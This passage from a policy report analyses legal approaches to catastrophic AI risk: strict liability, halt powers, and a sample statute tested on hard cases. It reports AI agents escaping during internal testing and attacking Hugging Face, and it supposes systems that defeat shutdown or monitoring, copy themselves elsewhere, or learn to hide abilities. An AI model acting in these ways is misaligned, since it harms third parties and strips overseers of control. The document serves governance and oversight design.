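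Severe penalties also make people less willing to report their own mistakes. An engineer who faces life in prison for reckless development will hire a lawyer before telling a regulator that a test went wrong. American airline pilots usually escape penalties for inadvertent errors that they promptly report to a confidential NASA program. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the EU could protect AI developers in a similar way. The protection should not extend to a company that repeatedly reports the same failure.

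In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a different kind of proposal, a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning that they would pay for it however careful they were. The common law already treats some activities this way. For example, someone who blasts rock with dynamite near houses pays for the broken windows even if no expert could have done the job better.

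The bill defines catastrophic harm as 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It counts deaths, injuries and damage over twelve months as well as in single events, so it would add up a string of separate poisonings, which SB 53 probably would not. A company could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted unexpectedly or on its own. Everyone who developed the model, or any model it was derived from, would be liable for the full damages, and they would have to divide the cost among themselves. Anyone who published a model's weights would be responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

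An advantage of strict liability for AI is that a victim would not have to show what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult when the evidence is on the company's servers and the field has few settled practices. Insurers would also want to inspect a company before covering it. But the bill applies only after a catastrophe. The Attorney General could ask for an injunction, but the only violation the bill creates is the harm itself, so a judge could not grant one until a disaster had already happened. The Hugging Face attack would not have triggered the bill. The bill also needs to define "high-capability AI model", a term that several of its clauses use.

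Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has suggested a way to make liability apply before a disaster occurs. Courts would award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a company causes a small harm in a way that could easily have caused one too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose an escaped model does $2 million of damage, and the jury finds that the same failure carried a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss from that disaster is $100 million, so the company would pay $102 million. This method would put a dollar figure on July's attack. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that did not happen, and experts for the two sides would differ by factors of a thousand.

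### Power to stop a model

The three federal proposals that Hashim and colleagues compared in December 2026 rely less on punishment than on a regulator's power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to a licence, because it would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a company would know less in advance about what might get its model blocked. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a rule that Hugging Face could have used.

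A power to block has the advantage that nobody needs to prove guilt. An official who has doubts about a model can say no, and if the doubts turn out to be unfounded, the company has lost some months of sales. But an approval that applies only at release comes too late for a case like July's, when the agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing and the model that did most of the damage was never going to be released. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of stopping the attack, because they might have seen the alert of 27 June and asked why the test was still running. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed.

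Speed is a problem for all of these powers. California filed its suit four months after an attack that lasted two and a half days. A regulator that wants to stop a test in progress needs authority to issue the order first and hold the hearing afterwards, as aviation officials can when they ground an aircraft. It also needs staff on duty at weekends, and the company needs a shutdown switch that its AI agents cannot access.

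## A sample definition tested on hard cases

A regulator who orders a company to stop a test needs a law that specifies which systems the order can cover. The sample text below is an illustration written for this report. No legislature has considered it, and its figures are examples.

The method for testing the definition comes from *Legislative drafting* (2026), a worked example by the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the British government's bills. In it, a fictional department wants sellers of fizzy pineapple drinks to report their sales. The drafter writes a short clause and sends it back with awkward questions, such as whether a trace of pineapple is enough, and whose location matters when a customer in Wales orders from a shop in England. One question exposes a flaw in the clause, which covers only businesses that turn over at least £1 million in the same year. A shop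 might not know until the year ended whether it should have been counting bottles from the start.

### The text

> Section 1. "Existential harm" means (a) the death of all or nearly all human beings, or (b) people throughout the world losing the power to replace or overrule whoever or whatever governs them, if no step open to them would be likely to restore it within 50 years.
>
> Section 2. An AI system gives a "warning result" if, in at least three of 300 trials of a test that the regulator has published, it (a) defeats an attempt to stop or monitor it, (b) copies itself to a computer outside its developer's control, or (c) provides a workable method of making a disease that could kill people worldwide.
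>
> Section 3. A person commits an offence if they (a) do anything to cause or prepare for existential harm, intending it to happen; or (b) know that an AI system has given a warning result and, without a permit, train, run or release the system in a way that adds to the danger.
>
> Section 4. Conduct adds to the danger if it makes an ability shown in the warning result stronger, easier to use or harder to stop. The court must ignore any similar system made by somebody else.
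>
> Section 5. Section 3(b) does not cover an experiment meant only to measure or reduce danger, if it takes place in containment that an independent inspector has approved. Expected benefits are not a defence. This Act binds the government.
>
> Section 6. A developer must run the published tests before a training run passes 10^26 operations, and again before releasing the system. A developer of any size must tell a named director and the regulator within 24 hours if its system does anything listed in section 2 even once, in a test or in use, or contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The regulator may then order the developer to stop training and running the system for up to 30 days, and must hold a hearing within that time.

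### The harm

Borrowing the definition of existential risk in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* would have left out a permanent world dictatorship, because that definition covers only human extinction. It would also have cut Section 1 to one line and avoided arguments about who governs whom. The Office of Tax Simplification's *Definitions in tax legislation and their contribution to complexity* (2013), a British study of what makes a definition good or bad, recommends reusing an existing definition where possible.

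Covering dictatorship makes the definition somewhat less certain. The word "probably" prevents a defendant from relying on a 1% chance of liberation, as in Greaves's example. The 50-year limit is cruder. A world dictatorship that lasted 69 years, as the Soviet Union did, would count as existential harm even though humanity recovered.

"Nearly all" is also vague. It covers a cult that spares its own members, but it is unclear whether it covers a plan to reduce humanity to 100 million people, which would kill almost 99% of those alive. McKinnon's extinction mechanism would be a more accurate test, but a prosecutor could not yet prove such a mechanism for AI.

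*Legislative definitions* (2017), from the office that drafts the laws of New South Wales, quotes the Australian judge Michael McHugh, who held that a court should insert the words of a definition into the operative rule before interpreting either. Applying this to section 3(a) produces an offence of preparing for a loss of self-government while intending that every step to restore it would probably fail for 50 years. Someone who planned to rule the world for only 40 years would have a defence. Few juries would believe that claim, but the drafter would do better to remove the time limit from what the defendant must intend.

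The offence uses the words "existential harm" only where the defendant wants the harm. A company's guilt under section 3(b) depends instead on a warning result. This was deliberate, so that the court would not have to estimate the chance of extinction, but it means that the definition of existential harm, the most carefully argued part of the text, would rarely matter in a case against a company.

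### The threshold

Section 2 sets an objective threshold by counting trials, whereas the British superintelligence draft relies on expert judgement. Expert judgement adapts better to new kinds of model, but honest experts can disagree, and an engineer cannot check alone whether the standard is met.

Counting has its own errors. Suppose a system defeats attempts to stop it once in every 200 tries. In 300 trials, the chances of seeing it do so never, once or twice are about 22%, 34% and 25%, so

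chance of a warning result = 1 − (0.222 + 0.335 + 0.252) ≈ 0.19

This system passes the test about four times in five. If people then gave it a million instructions to stop each day, it would defeat about 5,000 of them. Lowering the threshold from three trials in 300 to one would raise this system's chance of failing to 78%, but a system that defeats only one instruction in 3,000 would then fail about one test in ten, instead of almost never.

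The more basic difficulty is that the regulator would have no proper tests to publish. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a proposed federal framework, says that metrics for loss of control and recursive self-improvement do not yet exist, and neither does a certified body of assessors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The institute's main worry is that Congress could preempt state AI laws on the first day and then spend years building the federal replacement. The sample text could likewise take effect before its tests exist, so Section 3(b) should start only when they are ready, while the duty to report can start at once.

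The name of the threshold also matters because, in the New South Wales office's view, courts may use the ordinary meaning of a defined label to interpret its definition. If the label were "red alert", someone could argue that the threshold had not been met because nobody in the laboratory had been alarmed. "Warning result" is neutral enough to avoid that argument.

### Conduct, systems and contribution

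Section 3(b) allows developers to build a system with dangerous abilities, which the American superintelligence bill would forbid. They commit a crime only if they continue after discovering those abilities. This gives them fair notice, but it leaves the world exposed until the abilities are discovered, so section 3 would apply too late to stop a system that can escape in its first hour.

The text does not define "AI system". In the pineapple clause, the drafter left "pineapple" undefined because people know what one is. The same approach nearly works here, since section 2 limits which systems are covered. It excludes a thermostat, which never copies itself to somebody else's computer. But an old-fashioned computer worm does, and it often disables the software that monitors it. The worm's author could dispute at length whether it is AI. The British definition, which depends on adaptive behaviour,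 would exclude most worms but include a great many harmless programs.

Section 4 replaces the causal link with a comparison of a system's scores before and after the disputed training. Under California's SB 53, the test is whether the model "materially contributes" to the harm. The copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially. But respondents to the Office of Tax Simplification's paper singled out "material" as a word that can cause problems, and here a court would have to apply it to a catastrophe that has not happened. McKinnon points out that people can often judge that conduct made an outcome more likely without knowing by how much. An inspector applying Section 4 therefore does not need to say how much the change in scores adds to the risk of extinction.

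The shortcut produces some silly results. It treats a company that translates a system's controls into Portuguese as adding to the danger, because the translation makes the system's abilities easier to use. The permit office could resolve such cases quickly, but whether someone has committed a serious crime should not depend on officials' good judgment.

### Knowledge

The mental element of section 3(b) is actual knowledge of one fact, the warning result. The obvious alternative is recklessness, the standard in McKinnon's postericide and, with presumptions, in the British draft. Recklessness would cover more of the people who worry the public. Under the sample text, an executive who believes that a system has a 10% chance of killing everyone commits no offence if the system has passed every published test. Excluding this case is the tradeoff for not sending people to prison over disputed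 probabilities.

Without section 6, the definition would also fail to cover an executive who never opens the testers' emails. Section 6 requires someone to deliver each result to a named director. There would still be room for argument if the director left the message unread.

The knowledge requirement covers only the result. A team that tries to train out a dangerous ability, and accidentally teaches the system to hide it, has made the system harder to stop. Its members are guilty under the literal wording even though they meant well, unless they had a permit or were working in approved containment. Requiring them to know that their work added to the danger would fix this, but it would also give everyone else the same defence.

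### Exclusions

SB 53 puts its exclusions inside the definition of catastrophic risk. The New South Wales office advises against using definitions to settle rights and liabilities, and SB 53 shows why. Because its definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, that activity is exempt from every duty that uses the term, including the duty to plan. Section 5 of the sample is therefore separate from the definition and qualifies only one offence, so a laboratory with approved containment avoids prosecution but still has to report.

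ControlAI's draft has no comparable exclusion. It bars people charged with intentionally developing superintelligence from arguing that the work was an adjunct to research for other purposes, since any laboratory could make that claim. The sample text relies on inspectors to detect false claims of this kind, so its exclusion can work only as well as the inspections do.

Removing benefits as a defence is less harsh than it looks, because officials can still consider them before granting a permit. The accused loses the chance to persuade a jury afterwards that a benefit such as curing cancer justified the risk.

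### The lower trigger and the two tiers

Section 6 applies before any harm occurs, whereas most reporting triggers in the state statutes, the nearest alternative in American law, depend on death, injury or a catastrophe. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the federal discussion draft drops that requirement, but also leaves out the use of deception to evade controls or monitoring, the one part of California's list that arguably covered the Hugging Face attack. Section 6 covers evasion whether or not the system deceived anybody. The drawback is that a company running a thousand adversarial tests a week might have to send hundreds of reports, so many that officials would stop reading them.

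The power to halt a system is based on ControlAI's emergency directions, which ministers could give to a company that had broken no rule. Those directions would last up to six months and could be renewed if the minister laid reasons before Parliament. The sample's limit of thirty days, with a compulsory hearing, is gentler but may be too short, because an investigation of a large model could easily take longer.

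The two tiers use the same evidence for different purposes. One failure in 300 trials requires a report, and three make unlicensed work a potential crime. The system that misbehaves once in 200 tries has only a 19% chance of producing a warning result, but it has a 78% chance of triggering a report, after which the regulator can order more trials. A single threshold for both purposes would be either so low that people could be imprisoned because of flukes or so high that it would miss most systems like this one.

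Both tiers depend on the list in section 2, which is the arrangement's weakness. If a system can seize power by a route the list omits, such as bribing officials, it passes the tests and no one reports it until more than 50 people are dead. A regulator could add routes to the list, but only ones that somebody had already thought of.

Drafters also make ordinary mistakes, which are a particular problem in a criminal statute. ControlAI's section 20 sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), but section 13(7) concerns reviews by the home secretary. The offence of ignoring the prescribed precautions is in section 13(9). A judge might well correct such an obvious mistake, but the defendant's lawyer would argue against it.

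### Seven cases

Twenty people who want humanity to end ask a downloaded model to design a virus, and one of them orders laboratory equipment. They have committed the offence in section 3(a). Their messages prove what they intended, and the charge would be the same if they had used a textbook instead of the model. The offence covers more than the proposed crime of omnicide because it is complete as soon as one of them orders equipment.

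In the second case, a company's private test indicates a risk of loss of control. The system switches off its monitoring nine times in 300 trials, and the company continues training. The regulator did not publish this test, so the result does not count as a warning result and the company has not yet committed a crime. The company must still report within 24 hours, and the regulator can halt the training and order the published test. If the system also fails that test and the company continues training without a permit, everyone who knew and took part in the decision could be criminally liable. The prosecutor would then have to show that the later training strengthened the ability shown in the test, which requires saved copies of the system. ControlAI's draft would let ministers order a company to preserve such evidence. The sample text lacks this power and should include it.

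In the next case, researchers teach a small model to resist shutdown so that they can learn to detect the behaviour, using isolated computers that an independent inspector has approved. The researchers must report the ability, but section 5 protects them from prosecution. It is less clear whether that protection still applies if the model escapes, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A prosecutor could argue that the experiment was no longer contained, and the researchers could answer that they ran it where the inspector told them they could. The researchers' reading is fairer, because people should be able to rely on an official approval, but it may leave nobody criminally responsible for an escape that follows an inspector's mistake.

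A developer of an open-weight model runs the published tests, sees no failures and posts the weights online. Three months later a stranger spends $8,000 retraining the model and uses it to work on a pathogen. The developer is innocent because it knew of no warning result. Whether that is the right answer depends on what the regulator's tests covered. If those tests had included a modest budget for removing safeguards, the danger would have appeared before release, and the developer would have needed a permit. The halt order is useless after release because the copies are on other people's computers.

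The fifth case is the gradual loss of control, in which many firms lawfully hand work to AI systems until governments cannot take it back. Section 1(b) describes this outcome fairly well, but no other section applies because nobody intended it, no system resisted a command, and nobody died. The federal discussion draft would not help either. It omits the state laws' "single incident" requirement, so a regulator could add small disasters together, but this case has no disasters to add. The European Union's rules come slightly closer because they also cover societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

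A criminal gang uses AI to attack hospitals and power grids, killing 4,000 people and doing $30 billion of damage. Power is back within three weeks. The harm far exceeds the thresholds for catastrophe in the American bills that CSIS compares, but Section 3(a) does not apply, because the attack killed about one in two million of the people alive and the gang wanted ransom money. The developer still has to report, and the gang faces trial for murder under ordinary criminal law.

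The last case is an army that trains a system to command drones and to keep fighting when the enemy tries to disable it. The army ordered a system that can defeat attempts at shutdown, so a warning result is likely. The minister knows about it and, because section 5 binds the government, needs a permit like anybody else. But another office of the same government issues the permit, the file is secret, and a prosecutor who answers to the minister's colleagues decides whether to bring a charge. The law would have even less reach over a foreign army. ControlAI's draft would cover work abroad only where a substantial part of the technical or organizational steps took place in Britain, and a national law that tried to go further would run into the immunity that officials of one state usually have in another's courts.

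| Case | Section 3 offence | Section 6 duties | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group seeking extinction | Yes | Only for the model's developer | Plans to kill slightly fewer than "nearly all" |
| Company trains on after its own warning | Only after a published test confirms it | Yes | Needs saved copies as proof |
| Contained safety experiment | No | Yes, a report | An inspector's mistake |
| Open-weight release, later misused | Not the publisher, if the tests were clean | Tests before release, report after misuse | Nobody can recall the copies |
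| Many firms, slow loss of control | No | No | Nothing applies |
| Recoverable cyberattack | No | Yes | None; ordinary criminal law covers the gang |
| State military programme | Yes on paper | Yes on paper | The government polices itself |

### Revising section 6

The slow loss of control is the only case in which the harm meets the definition but no one is guilty of an offence. Creating a duty would fix this better than changing section 4 to let the court add everyone's conduct together. Under that change, if 1,000 firms had each caused a thousandth of the loss, either all of them or none would be guilty, and the manager of a payroll company could stand trial for the same offence as the cult.

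Lawyers who want to criminalize climate change have faced the same problem, since no single emitter warms the planet. Opinio Juris' *Can Ecocide Save the Planet?* (2020) describes two solutions. If global warming is part of the crime, prosecutors have to prove the causal links and a state of mind that matches them. If the crime is simply releasing more than a set quantity of greenhouse gas, they have to prove only that the defendant meant to release that much. The sample text could adopt the quantity rule with one more sentence in section 6:

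> An organisation that relies on AI systems to supply food, power, money, health care or public administration to more than one million people must show each year that people could run the service for 30 days without those systems.

The fifth case now triggers a duty. A ministry without enough trained staff would fail the drill while there was still time to hire more. The sixth case also improves, because hospital staff who had practised working without the software would cope better with an attack.

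But the new sentence breaks parts of the definition that worked before. Unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide, which do the same damage whoever releases them, AI-run services are not interchangeable, and the number of customers is a poor measure of how much control people have lost. Ten suppliers with 900,000 customers each would serve nine million people, yet none of the suppliers would have to hold a drill.

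Leaving "AI system" undefined becomes a serious fault. It was tolerable when section 2 separated dangerous systems from harmless ones, but the new duty applies to any AI on which a service relies. A supermarket chain that uses software to predict how many bananas to order would have to prove that it could operate without that software. Adding the British definition would not help, because such software also adapts to its data.

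The revision also makes the military case worse. An armed force that feeds, pays and treats more than a million people would have to tell the regulator which of its supply systems it could no longer run by hand, and that list would be very valuable to an enemy. The defence ministry would demand an exemption and probably get one. The law would then allow the armed force to lose human skills that banks must keep.

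The duty would also cost a benefits office $60 million a year if it had replaced 5,000 clerks with software and needed to keep 1,000 of them in practice at $60,000 each. A commercial firm with the same bill would lose business to foreign rivals that had no such duty, and that kind of competition is one of the pressures that push people out of these jobs in the first place.

Passing the drill would show that the clerks could run the payments for a month. It would not prove that people were still in charge, because an elected government might still be unable to order the clerks to do it.
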